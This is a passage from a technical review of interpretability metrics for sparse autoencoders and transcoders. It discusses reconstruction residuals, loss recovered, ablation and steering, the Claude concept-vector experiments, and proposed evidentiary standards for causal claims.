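Explained variance also does not measure the share of behaviour explained. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs for the same site in Gemma 3 1B, testing predictions of how groups of latents jointly affect three behaviours, including subject-verb agreement. Unexplained variance correlated only weakly (−0.01 to −0.11) with errors in the sign of the predicted effect. A measure based on how latents' effects combine correlated more strongly with these errors, at 0.27 to 0.40 or slightly above.

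Loss recovered is a closer measure of the model's behaviour, but it isn't a share of that behaviour either, because it can exceed 1. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a value of 1.03, which means that the model predicted text slightly better from the SAE's reconstruction than from the original activations.

### Predicting the residual

If the residual were pure noise, nothing should predict it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted regressions on 150,000 of them and tested on the rest. One regression predicts the residual from the original activation x:

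x − x̂ ≈ Bx + c

where B is a matrix and c a constant vector. Its R² on the test data ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, depending on the SAE. A separate regression predicted the residual's squared length, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95.

For example, if a layer has two perpendicular features and the SAE has learned only one of them, the residual is the activation's component along the other. That component is a linear function of x, so the regression predicts it perfectly. If the SAE has instead learned both directions, but one latent fires only when its feature is stronger than 0.5, the residual contains the whole feature at a strength of 0.3 and none of it at 0.8. No linear function of x can reproduce this, so the regression cannot predict the residual perfectly. A linearly predictable residual therefore suggests missing features, while an unpredictable one suggests errors made by the SAE itself.

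The results fit this account in one respect, since the residual vector was less predictable for wider SAEs, which should have missed fewer features. Engels and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the regression merely corrected the length of the Gemma reconstructions, which were about 10% too short. If it had, its predictions would have pointed in nearly the same direction as x, but their cosine similarity with x was only about 0.5.

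According to the paper's summary, about half of the error vector is linearly predictable. Shi and colleagues caution that the paper's R² is an average over the dimensions of the activation, which may differ from the share of the residual's total variance that the regression explains. For example, if one dimension has a variance of 9 and an R² of 0.1, and another has a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.9, the average R² is 0.5. But the regression explains only 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 of the total variance of 10, or 18%.

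Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Averaging over a million tokens hides this, but a researcher studying one of the difficult tokens may find that a larger SAE helps very little.

### Does the error have a floor?

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the unexplained share of variance as the number of latents D grows. Shi and colleagues give it as

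unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × D^(−0.317)

The fitted value is 0.31 for 16,384 latents, 0.25 for 131,072 and 0.22 for about a million. It never drops below 0.186 however large D becomes, so on this fit no SAE of this kind would reach the 0.85 in our hypothetical panel.

Engels and colleagues then added the regression's prediction to the SAE's reconstruction and measured what was still unexplained. In the middle layers, this remainder stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, so a larger dictionary mainly reduced the predictable part of the residual. In other layers, the remainder fell somewhat.

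Extrapolating a floor doesn't prove that it exists. The formula 3.02 / ln D, where D is the number of latents, stays within 0.006 of the fitted curve between 16,384 and a million latents, but it approaches zero as D grows. At a billion latents, it gives 0.15, while the fitted curve gives 0.19. I don't propose the formula as a serious theory, but the SAEs compared had slightly different L0 values, which could easily hide a difference of 0.006.

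The floor may also depend on the training text. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on medical questions and answers, using the same layer of Gemma 2. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than the general-purpose ones and left a smaller, less linearly predictable residual. Some improvement is unsurprising because a medical dictionary has fewer topics to cover, but the result suggests that some of the error that looks irreducible in a general dictionary comes from a shortage of latents for specialised subjects.

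Noise in the activations could also produce a floor. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which SAEs trained on random Gaussian data had a fitted exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small. Doubling the dictionary would therefore reduce the width-dependent part of the error by about 3% for the noise and 16% for GPT-2. Shi and colleagues also warn against deriving the floor from the minimum overlap between feature directions, because that formula applies to linear readouts of feature values and an SAE rebuilds activations non-linearly. We therefore can't use the floor to work out how many features a layer has.

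Residuals are also sizeable for newer models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports a residual of 0.28 for Gemma 3 1B with 32 active latents and 0.20 with 128, and treats such values as small enough to support the sparsity assumption. I find this unconvincing, because quadrupling the number of active latents reduced the residual by only about a quarter. A layer with a substantial non-sparse component could produce the same pattern.

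### What the two parts may contain

Engels and colleagues propose that the residual comes from features the SAE hasn't learned, dense structure that no small set of latents can capture, and errors the SAE introduces. They suspect that the linearly predictable part of the residual is mostly unlearned features and dense structure, and that the rest is mostly error the SAE introduces.

To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the predictable part left 54% of that part's variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on automated interpretability. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. If the predictable part were mainly a sparse sum of missing features, I would have expected the new SAE to explain more than 46% of its variance.

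Another test uses linear regression to predict a vector's squared length from the vector itself. Suppose an activation has two perpendicular features with unit directions w₁ and w₂, each either off or on, with strengths of 3 and 4 when on. Its squared length is then 0, 9, 16 or 25, and its inner product with 3w₁ + 4w₂ gives the same values, so a linear regression can predict the squared length. This works less well when features overlap or vary in strength. The prediction was almost perfect for whole activations. It was notably worse for the unpredictable part of the residual than for the predictable part, which suggests that the unpredictable part contains fewer features.

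Engels and colleagues also tested their method on artificial activations made from an SAE's own latents, with known amounts of noise. Their estimates of dense structure and introduced error correlated with the noise representing each one at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. The method failed on sums of random directions, so it depends on the structure of the activations.

If the SAE introduces the unpredictable error, a better encoder might remove some of it. The researchers kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part. So the encoder's choice of latents is probably not the main cause of the unpredictable error, although the dictionary's directions could still be wrong.

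### Features that are not single directions

Some features may not fit the one-direction model. Shi and colleagues review studies in which the days of the week form a circle in a language model's activations. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, transplanting only the circular part of an activation from one prompt to another had most of the effect of transplanting the whole activation. GPT-2 small also has clean circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it. Circles can also arise from several correlated one-dimensional features, as in the word autoencoders described earlier.

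We can calculate how an SAE might handle a feature that takes any position on a circle. Four latents pointing north, south, east and west can rebuild every position exactly, with at most two active at once. If only one may be active, K evenly spaced latents leave this share of the squared length unexplained on average:

1/2 − sin(2π/K) / (4π/K)

The share left out is 18% for 4 latents, 2.3% for 12 and 0.6% for 24. A penalty on active latents can therefore lead an SAE to cover the circle with many latents, each covering a short arc. With 24 equally active latents, the number of effective features is 24, although the circle is one feature in two dimensions. Neighbouring latents are 15 degrees apart and have a squared overlap of 0.93. A reader of the panel would infer heavy superposition and interference, but neither is present. The error still approaches zero as the number of latents grows,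 so curvature alone doesn't impose a minimum error.

Trained SAEs do something similar. Shi and colleagues describe a study of Llama 3.1 8B in which explained variance for curved concepts kept rising as the researchers allowed more latents, far beyond the number of dimensions the concept occupied. Individual latents responded to limited ranges of a concept's values. For the concept of years, most dictionaries had some latents for the final digit and others for the decade. The researchers could group the latents for colours, days and temperatures using statistics on which latents fire together, but not using the similarity between their directions.

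*From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions, each with a centre and a ten-dimensional subspace of local variation, and uses these as units instead of directions. SAEs had lower reconstruction error in every comparison, partly because they can combine latents from the whole dictionary, whereas this method must assign each activation to one region. Reconstruction error is therefore not enough to determine whether directions or regions are the better units.

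### Three fractions called "unexplained"

Researchers call several quantities unexplained besides the residual's share of the variance. One comes from circuit tracing, which follows a model's computation from the prompt to the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced an 18-layer language model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately, with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder imitates the MLPs using latents that can each contribute to several layers. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a set of prompts that left out easy predictions.

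To study a single prompt, the researchers add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. The result matches the original model exactly only because the error nodes supply what the transcoder fails to reproduce. These corrections are specific to the input, so the match holds only for that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

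The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. Shi and colleagues report a score of 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders of the same total size. In the cross-layer version, the remaining 39% of the influence passes through error nodes.

Much of the improvement probably comes from shorter paths. The average path had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. If every step had the same chance q of avoiding an error node, a path of L steps would avoid them all with probability q^L. Under this assumption, q is about 0.76 for the separate transcoders and 0.81 for the cross-layer one, a much smaller difference than the one between the two scores. Shortening the paths without changing q would raise the score from 0.37 to about 0.54. This calculation is rough,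 but a score based on individual connections instead of whole paths also rose only from 0.78 to 0.80.

The third quantity is the share of prompts for which people feel they understand how the model produced its response. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that circuit tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

| What researchers count | Unexplained share | Model |
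|---|---|---|
| Variance of activations | 19% at the fitted floor | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 |
| Influence along paths | 39% | An 18-layer model |
| Prompts | About three quarters | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

No formula can convert one of these shares into another, even for a single model. A residual that holds 15% of the variance could carry none of the influence on the output, if no later layer uses its directions, or all of it, if the output depends only on them. An average of 39% missing influence could mean that 39% is missing on every prompt, or that 39 prompts in 100 are entirely unexplained and the rest fully explained. Even when a prompt has only 10% missing, the explanation may be unsatisfying if that 10% contains the step the researcher wanted to understand.

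### Do later layers use the residual?

When a reconstruction replaces an activation, the model's predictions usually get worse. This may be because the residual contained information that later layers used, or because the reconstruction is unlike the activations those layers received in training and they process it badly. An early experiment seemed to support the second explanation, because SAE errors worsened predictions more than random errors of the same length. Engels and colleagues cite follow-up work in which this difference disappeared when SAE errors were compared with more realistic errors, which pointed in the direction of the difference between two real activations.

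Engels and colleagues also added each part of the residual back to the reconstruction. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, both parts improved the predictions roughly in proportion to their size. The unpredictable part therefore affects the output, but it may not contain features, because the residual includes the SAE's mistakes with the opposite sign. If a latent for French wrongly fires on a Spanish sentence, the residual contains the same amount of French with a minus sign. Adding the residual back corrects the mistake, even though the original activation contained no French.

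The same problem affects evidence from circuits. Shi and colleagues report that removing error nodes from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, severely disrupted a circuit, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. The circuit clearly depended on the error nodes, but they could have supplied information or cancelled mistakes. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* still found some correlation between activations at different points in a text after removing every active latent, and suggests the reconstruction residual as one reason. That residual may therefore contain structure that persists across tokens, though the model need not use it.

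Swapping residuals between prompts would be a better test. The next verb should be "is" after "The key to the cabinets" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinets". A researcher could keep the SAE's reconstruction of the singular prompt and add the residual from the plural one. If the residual only keeps activations within the range that later layers normally receive, the model should still give "is" a higher probability than "are". If "are" becomes the more probable verb, the residual carried information about the subject that the dictionary had missed. Swapping the predictable and unpredictable parts of the residual separately would show which part carried that information.

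## Interventions and predictions of behaviour

A panel describes what a layer contains, but the network may not use all of it. Shi and colleagues point out that people can describe a feature well in words even if nothing later in the network depends on it. To find out what a network uses, researchers change an activation and see how the output changes. They can also try to predict the network's mistakes from its representations, without changing anything.

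### Three ways to change an activation

Ablation removes part of an activation. If latent i has activity zᵢ and direction dᵢ, ablating it changes the activation h to

h − zᵢdᵢ

Researchers can also ablate a whole direction or activation, but they must then choose what to replace it with. Zero ablation inserts zeros, mean ablation inserts the average over many inputs, and resample ablation inserts the value from a different input. Later layers may never have received anything like a vector of zeros in training, so some of the damage from zero ablation may come from giving those layers an unfamiliar input. Resampled values are more realistic.

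Steering adds a multiple of a direction instead:

h + αdᵢ

Steering along a latent's direction works even on inputs where the latent is inactive, whereas ablating an inactive latent does nothing. But strong enough steering can change the output even if the network rarely uses that direction by itself. A successful edit is also only weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own features, since SAEs with nearly frozen directions matched trained ones on causal editing.

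The third method replaces the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and lets the network continue. This tests the dictionary as a whole.

### Loss recovered depends on the baseline

Researchers measure the damage from such a replacement with cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss recovered puts this damage on a scale:

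loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction, and L_ablated is the loss after ablating the whole activation. The score therefore depends on how much the ablation raises the loss.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, avoid this problem by reporting the increase in loss directly. GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.139 on their test text. In layer 6, an ordinary SAE raised it by 0.228, and an SAE trained to preserve the model's output raised it by 0.124. Suppose that zero ablation would give a loss of 10 and mean ablation a loss of 6 (both figures are invented). The scores would be:

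| SAE | L0 | Increase in loss | Loss recovered, zero ablation | Loss recovered, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.8 | 0.228 | 96.7% | 92.0% |
| Trained on output | 36.8 | 0.124 | 98.2% | 95.7% |

One SAE raises the loss almost twice as much as the other (0.228 versus 0.124), but they look nearly the same when zero ablation is the baseline. The raw increases are easier to interpret. The typical probability of the correct token falls by about 20% with the first SAE and about 12% with the second.

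An SAE that always returned the average activation would be useless, and its explained variance would be 0. Its loss recovered would also be 0 with mean ablation as the baseline, but with zero ablation it would be (10 − 6) / (10 − 3.139), or 58%. Values of loss recovered from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same baseline, layer and text.

### Variance that hardly affects the output

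Braun and colleagues suspected that ordinary SAEs waste latents on details that don't affect the network's output. They therefore inserted the SAE's reconstruction into the network and trained the SAE to keep the network's predictions close to the originals. The main version also trains the SAE to keep the activations in later layers close to the originals. At the same L0, these SAEs increased the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did.

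One example of the waste comes from layer 10 of GPT-2 small. The researchers plotted the latents of both kinds of SAE on a two-dimensional map that places similar directions close together. One region contained 593 latents from the ordinary SAE and only 2 from the SAE trained on output. These latents pointed partly away from the direction in which the layer's activations vary most.

That direction has extreme values at the first token of a text and smaller outliers at the markers between documents. To test whether the rest of its variation matters, the researchers replaced the component along it with values from other texts at every position except the first. The model's predictions barely changed, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of 0.01. This was lower than for any of the other 29 directions tested, all of which had less variance.

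The direction with the most variance had the least effect on the output, at least after the first token. An SAE that ignored this direction at those later tokens would lose explained variance and almost nothing else. The figure of 593 latents needs more caution, because they make up less than 2% of the roughly 33,000 active ones. They also point only partly along this direction, and some respond to recognisable properties of the text, so they may have other functions.

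Explained variance can also be low for a harmless reason. In a version trained on the output alone, reconstructions in layer 6 averaged 31% of the original length. Even if a reconstruction of that length pointed in exactly the right direction, its squared error would be (1 − 0.31)², or 48% of the activation's squared length. Later layers rescale their inputs, so they can largely correct for the shorter length.

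But that version also shows why preserving behaviour isn't enough. Its activations in later layers were far from the originals, so the network seems to have reached similar predictions through different computations. Two training runs also produced quite different latents. The main version, which had to keep later activations close to the originals, did not have this problem.

The interference number also changed with the training method. For two layer 6 SAEs that increased loss by similar amounts, the average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.17 higher in the ordinary SAE than in the one trained on output alone.

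### A small component with a large effect

A component can also have little variance and a large effect. The clearest example comes from the AI company Anthropic, which studied its own Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that dispose a model to say particular words. They measured how a small change to a layer's activation h changes the final layer's activation, at the same position or later in the text, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

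J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The model's output matrix W_U converts the final activation into a score for each token. Each row of W_U J is therefore a direction in the earlier layer for one token. Adding the direction for "rugby" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "rugby" at some point.

The researchers then needed a representation of each concept that did not come from these directions. They recorded the activation just before Claude's answer to a prompt such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split this concept vector into a token part, which was its best approximation as a weighted sum of 16 token directions with no negative weights, and a remainder. The token part typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

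To compare the token part of a vector with the remainder, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. If it was about to say "soccer", they replaced either the token part or the remainder of the soccer vector with that of the rugby vector, scaling both changes to the same size. The new word entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the token part and in 5% when they swapped the remainder. The 5% fell to zero when they swapped the remainder but held the relevant token directions at their original values.

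Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly built into the method, which selects directions that influence the model's output. A further experiment is more convincing. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to infer the unstated concept "spider". The researchers estimated a vector for each unstated concept from other prompts that implied it. Across 90 such questions, exchanging the token part alone changed the model's top answer to fit the new concept 61% of the time, although this part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance. Exchanging the remainder did so 28% of the time, or 6% with the token part held fixed.

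Two details affect how we should interpret the 59% and 5%. Length is proportional to the square root of variance, so the remainder is normally almost four times as long as the token part. Scaling both to the same length therefore compares their effects per unit of length, not their effects in normal use. The token part's small share of the variance also depends on the limit of 16. There are more tokens than dimensions, and Gurnee and colleagues note that the token directions may together span the whole layer, so a longer list would leave a smaller remainder.

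The remainder also affects behaviour. In one experiment, Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, which requires counting characters. The researchers changed the token directions for that count from the forties to the sixties. Claude's answer changed accordingly when they asked for the line's length, but it still broke the lines in the same place when continuing the passage. The model evidently also had the count in another form, which it used to break lines. Whether a component matters therefore depends on which behaviour we test.

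Anthropic published the study, and outsiders can't repeat the 59% experiment because they don't have the weights of the Claude models. They can apply the method to open models, which would test the general finding but not these figures. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache explain that they questioned one of the study's authors while the report was still being revised, and that some of the revisions responded to their queries. Their commentary offers some outside scrutiny of the study but doesn't replicate it.

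In ordinary activations, the token part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. The 15% of variance that our hypothetical SAE fails to reconstruct could in principle include the entire token part, and the explained variance in our panel would still be 0.85.

### A latent can point the right way and never fire

The experiments so far concern how much of an activation a dictionary captures, but ablation can also test a single latent that seems to match a feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) did this in a toy network with 32 features and 8 neurons. The network represented only the 22 most important features. Bal trained two SAEs with 128 latents each, a good one that kept 4 latents active and a deliberately degraded one that kept 13.

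Bal counted a feature as recovered if its best-matching latent had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. Bal then presented each feature by itself 500 times and checked whether that latent fired. In the good SAE, all 22 features passed the cosine test, but for 2 of them the latent never fired.

In the degraded SAE, the best match never fired for 17 of the 22 features. The paper's summary describes this as 77% of the features that passed the cosine test, but that can't be right, because the paper also reports that only about 11% of features passed in this SAE, which is two or three out of 22. After Bal retrained both SAEs with stricter control of randomness, 18 features passed in the degraded SAE, and 3 of their latents never fired. In the good SAE, 2 out of 22 again never fired. The relevant rates are therefore 9% for the good SAE and 17% for the degraded one, though the second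 is shaky because retraining changed the number of recovered features so much.

A match in direction is different from a match in firing, because the decoder sets a latent's direction and the encoder determines when it fires. A cosine computed from the decoder doesn't measure what the encoder does.

The good SAE had silent latents because the toy network stored features 1 and 8 in opposite directions, and the same latent was the best match for both. It fired every time feature 1 was present but never for feature 8, because a latent's activity can't be negative. Ablating it on inputs with feature 8 therefore did nothing. Yet when Bal forced the latent to a negative value, feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. The latent could therefore be used to steer feature 8 very precisely, even though someone monitoring it would miss the feature completely.

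All five silent latents in the second run came from opposite pairs like this one. A signed cosine would have revealed them without any intervention. Another latent with a slightly smaller cosine may also point towards feature 8 and fire for it. The result therefore reflects the matching rule as much as it reflects SAEs. Checking whether a latent fires is still worthwhile, because it takes only one pass through the encoder and can catch cases where a latent points the right way but other latents fire instead.

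Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, with 83 concepts and a looser threshold of 0.5. Only 7 concepts had a match, and one of the matching latents never fired. With so few matches, the true rate of matching latents that never fire could be anywhere from below 1% to nearly 60%.

Mean squared overlap uses only directions and ψ uses only activity, so Bal's experiment shows that one can be accurate for a feature when the other is not. If a dictionary has only one latent for two opposite features, the interference number omits their overlap, and ψ counts activity for only one of them.

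### Predicting failures from angles

The most encouraging evidence for a geometric metric comes from *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study that didn't alter any activations. Lu, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the angles between representations predict which combinations of ideas a model will get wrong. They reasoned that two representations should be harder to recover together if they overlap.

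Their score for a set S of representations a₁, a₂ and so on is

maxᵢ (1/|S|) Σⱼ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

The researchers calculate this measure by adding up each representation's overlaps with the set, dividing each total by the size of the set, and taking the largest result. With two representations, the measure ranks combinations by the absolute cosine between the two. They can compute it without showing the model the combined question.

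The researchers tested the score on three tasks. In SCAN, small networks translate commands such as "jump left twice" into sequences of actions, including combinations they haven't seen in training. The researchers trained 24 of these networks, varying their width and the share of commands they saw. The other two tasks used Llama-3.2-3B. One used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. For that question, the researchers took one representation from "author of *1984*" and another from "birth year of George Orwell". The other used factual questions in ten languages other than English, and the researchers compared the representation of the English question with a set of directions typical of text in the other language.

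The correlations between the score and a correct answer were mostly negative, as predicted:

| Task | Correlation for individual items |
|---|---|
| SCAN, 24 small networks | −0.28 to +0.05 |
| Two-step questions | −0.21 |
| Facts in ten languages | −0.08 (Chinese) to −0.29 (Dutch) |

The positive values in SCAN came from networks that got over 99% of commands right, where there was little left to predict.

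For the two-step questions, the paper's main text reports a much stronger correlation of −0.855. This correlation uses averages over groups of questions with similar scores, which removes most of the variation in difficulty between individual questions. It shows a clear trend, but the correlation of −0.21 for individual questions better indicates how well the angle predicts a single answer. At −0.21, the angle explains about 4% of the variance in correctness.

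A weak predictor can still be useful for choosing what to test. Lu and colleagues ranked the questions by score and used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how concentrated the failures were near the top. A random order would score about the same as the failure rate. The ranking scored 0.42 for Dutch, where the failure rate was 0.22, and 0.77 for Korean, where the failure rate was 0.71.

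Several controls support the result. In both Llama tasks, the researchers kept only cases where the model could handle the parts separately, so the failures weren't simply due to missing knowledge. They analysed each language separately, because a language with little training data could have both large overlaps and many errors. In SCAN, longer commands are harder, but the pattern largely held among commands of the same length. It was weaker for the shortest ones.

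The biggest doubt concerns how the data were prepared. Activations for the two-step questions clustered by question type, and the researchers subtracted each cluster's average before measuring angles. Without this step, the correlation was +0.18, so larger overlaps went with more correct answers. They argue that differences between clusters hide the effect, and they did find the expected trend within pairs of clusters. That is reasonable, but they identified the clusters by looking at plots of the activations. A test on new questions, with the clusters fixed in advance, would be more convincing.

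Results for whole topics were less consistent. With 20 topics per language, the correlation between a topic's score and the model's accuracy on that topic was negative in all 11 languages, including English, but the p-value was below 0.05 in only four. The researchers also trained each SCAN network only once. They compared their rankings with chance, not with other predictors such as how often a fact appears in text, so we don't know how much the angles add to what a developer could already guess.

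The study also does not show that overlap causes the errors. Testing that would require changing the angle between two representations while holding everything else fixed, and measuring whether the model's accuracy changes. Lu and colleagues do not determine when overlap helps, as it did for correlated words in the autoencoders described earlier.

### From these experiments to the panel's numbers

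The study by Lu and colleagues is the best evidence here that interference has predictive validity, but they measured overlaps between the representations needed for one question, while the panel uses mean squared overlap. That measure gives a whole layer one value, so it can't indicate which questions the model will fail. It might still predict which of two networks makes more errors overall. In SCAN, networks that were trained on more of the possible commands had concepts closer to right angles and made fewer mistakes, but the wider training could have caused both.

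The experiments on GPT-2 small and Claude add to the earlier evidence that explained variance poorly predicts how much of a network's behaviour a dictionary would preserve.

Even loss recovered, which does measure the model's output, averages over ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active token directions at each position, except those for words the model was likely to output next. In the strongest version of this intervention, accuracy on two-step questions dropped almost to zero, while most predictions on ordinary text changed much less. A dictionary that missed these directions might therefore have a high loss recovered and still be a poor guide to how the model reasons.

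None of these studies tested ψ. The nearest evidence is the earlier work on adversarial training, where some networks became more robust as ψ rose and others as it fell. If a layer in one network has a ψ of 1.8 and a layer in another has a ψ of 1.5, nobody can yet tell from those values alone which network will be easier to fool, or which will fail to combine two facts.

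## Standards proposed for interpretability metrics

A ψ of 1.8 can be good evidence for one claim about a layer and worthless for another. Several groups have proposed rules for matching evidence to claims, mostly in 2025 and 2026. They wrote these rules for claims about single features, explanations of a model's behaviour, or methods such as SAEs, so none fits a panel of summary numbers exactly.

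### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that someone might make about a feature. If the feature is French text, they are:

| Level | What the claim means for French text |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder predicts whether the text is French better with the activation than without it |
| Accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind, such as a linear one, recovers the feature to a stated accuracy |
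| Identification | The method has found the direction that the network uses for French |
| Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Causal deployment | Changing the French feature changes the output by the route that the researcher claims |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of interventions that played no part in building it |

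The claims generally get more demanding down the table, but proving one doesn't prove all those above it. Steering a model with a direction that is only roughly right gives some evidence of causal deployment, but not of identification. Functional substitution doesn't guarantee mechanistic faithfulness either. When Braun and colleagues trained SAEs only on GPT-2's output, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions, but its later layers computed them differently.

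None of the panel's three numbers establishes any of these claims by itself. Explained variance doesn't refer to any particular feature, and functional substitution requires measuring the model's behaviour. Calling ψ "features per neuron" seems to assume that the features have already been identified, since it is hard to count them otherwise.

### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a rule from econometrics. An economist who claims that a policy raised wages has to state the assumptions under which the data support that claim. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy behind it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

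They list four assumptions for SAEs: that the dictionary recovers the network's own feature directions, that those features don't break down into simpler ones, that each latent stands for one concept, and that the dictionary captures every feature that matters causally. A good score for reconstruction or interpretability doesn't establish any of the four.

In an audit of ten papers, Lin and Liu found no section devoted to such assumptions. Eight of the ten fully or partly relied on a validation score instead. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and a single person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the practice is. A follow-up with two coders and 30 papers again found none, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section is unlikely to appear. Lin and Liu point out that the case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts.

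*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a more formal version of the same discipline. Researchers should declare a set of queries about the network, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure of error D. Each explanation e then has a risk:

risk of e = average over queries q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

In our panel, each query could be "What activation does the layer produce for this text?", the permitted explanations could be all SAEs with a given width and L0, and D could be the squared error. The lowest risk among the permitted explanations shows whether any of them is adequate. An unexplained share of 15% is only an upper limit on that minimum, since a better SAE with the same width and L0 might exist.

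The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest risk, ignoring harmless differences such as the order of the latents. If several fit equally well, the paper proposes that researchers report all of them, or at least describe the set. For our panel, that could mean training several SAEs with an explained variance of about 0.85 and publishing the range of ψ across them. The paper also proposes including uncertainty estimates, a comparison with random networks and a statement of scope.

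Removing a query can't make an explanation unique, because every explanation that answered all the queries exactly still answers the rest, and others may now fit too. A dictionary that must both reconstruct activations and support edits therefore has at most as many exact alternatives as one that only has to reconstruct activations. The paper exempts exploratory work, so a researcher who uses ψ only to choose which layers to study next wouldn't have to meet all the proposed standards.

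### From an effect to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues argue that measurement choices form part of the evidence, and they also draw five principles from the history of neuroscience. One is to treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. Researchers who build a panel on latents assume that single directions are the right unit, but some GPT-2 latents were unstable even though their subspace was reproducible, which suggests that the subspace is sometimes a better unit.

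Another principle is to distinguish the information a network represents from the information it uses. Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts song immediately, but song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate disruption came from disturbing downstream circuits, so it did not reveal what the region contributes. Similarly, when researchers switch off an attention head in a language model, later components can partly compensate.

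The remaining principles concern how the parts depend on one another and what stays the same across conditions. In mice, activity that prepares a movement recovers after researchers briefly silence one hemisphere's motor planning area, but not after they silence both. Testing one side alone could have suggested that that side didn't matter. Similarly, a latent whose removal has no effect may have a backup.

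### Explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes criteria that philosophers of science have proposed for choosing between theories that fit the same data and applies them to interpretability. A valid explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a chain of causes and make testable predictions. A panel traces no causes, so it doesn't meet these conditions, but the dictionary behind it could be part of an explanation that does.

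Among valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer those with more "virtues". They give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that the explanation was not built to fit) and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit improves

log(probability of the data given E) − complexity of E

They suspect that SAEs do badly here. Some latents have little effect on the model's output, so they act as free parameters, and researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason.

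L0 measures simplicity by the number of active latents, whereas description length measures it by the number of bits needed to specify them. Suppose 32 latents are active and all sets of 32 are equally likely. Specifying the set takes about 330 bits with a dictionary of 16,384 latents and about 522 bits with one of roughly a million, although L0 is 32 in both cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that choosing SAEs by description length avoids unwanted splitting and gives a principled choice of width. If that holds generally, this method would remove one of the main ways ψ can rise without any change in the network.

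The virtues have no agreed weights, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the right measure of simplicity is an open problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts using such preferences to narrow the permitted explanations, but cites work in which many incompatible circuits remained after researchers selected for both faithfulness and minimality.

### Five dimensions of evaluation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, offer the most practical of these proposals, with formulas and a protocol. They would have researchers define the scope, choose baselines such as random directions, apply the method under varied settings, evaluate it on five dimensions, and report all five, including failures:

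| Dimension | What researchers would measure for an SAE |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance assigned to a latent matches the effect of intervening on it |
| Completeness | Reconstruction, loss recovered and unexplained variance |
| Stability | Whether latents recur across training runs |
| Causal validity | Whether a latent is necessary, sufficient and specific for a behaviour |
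| Human interpretability | Whether different people, and language models, describe a latent the same way |

Stability has a particularly simple formula for changes in settings:

sensitivity = (highest value − lowest value) / average value

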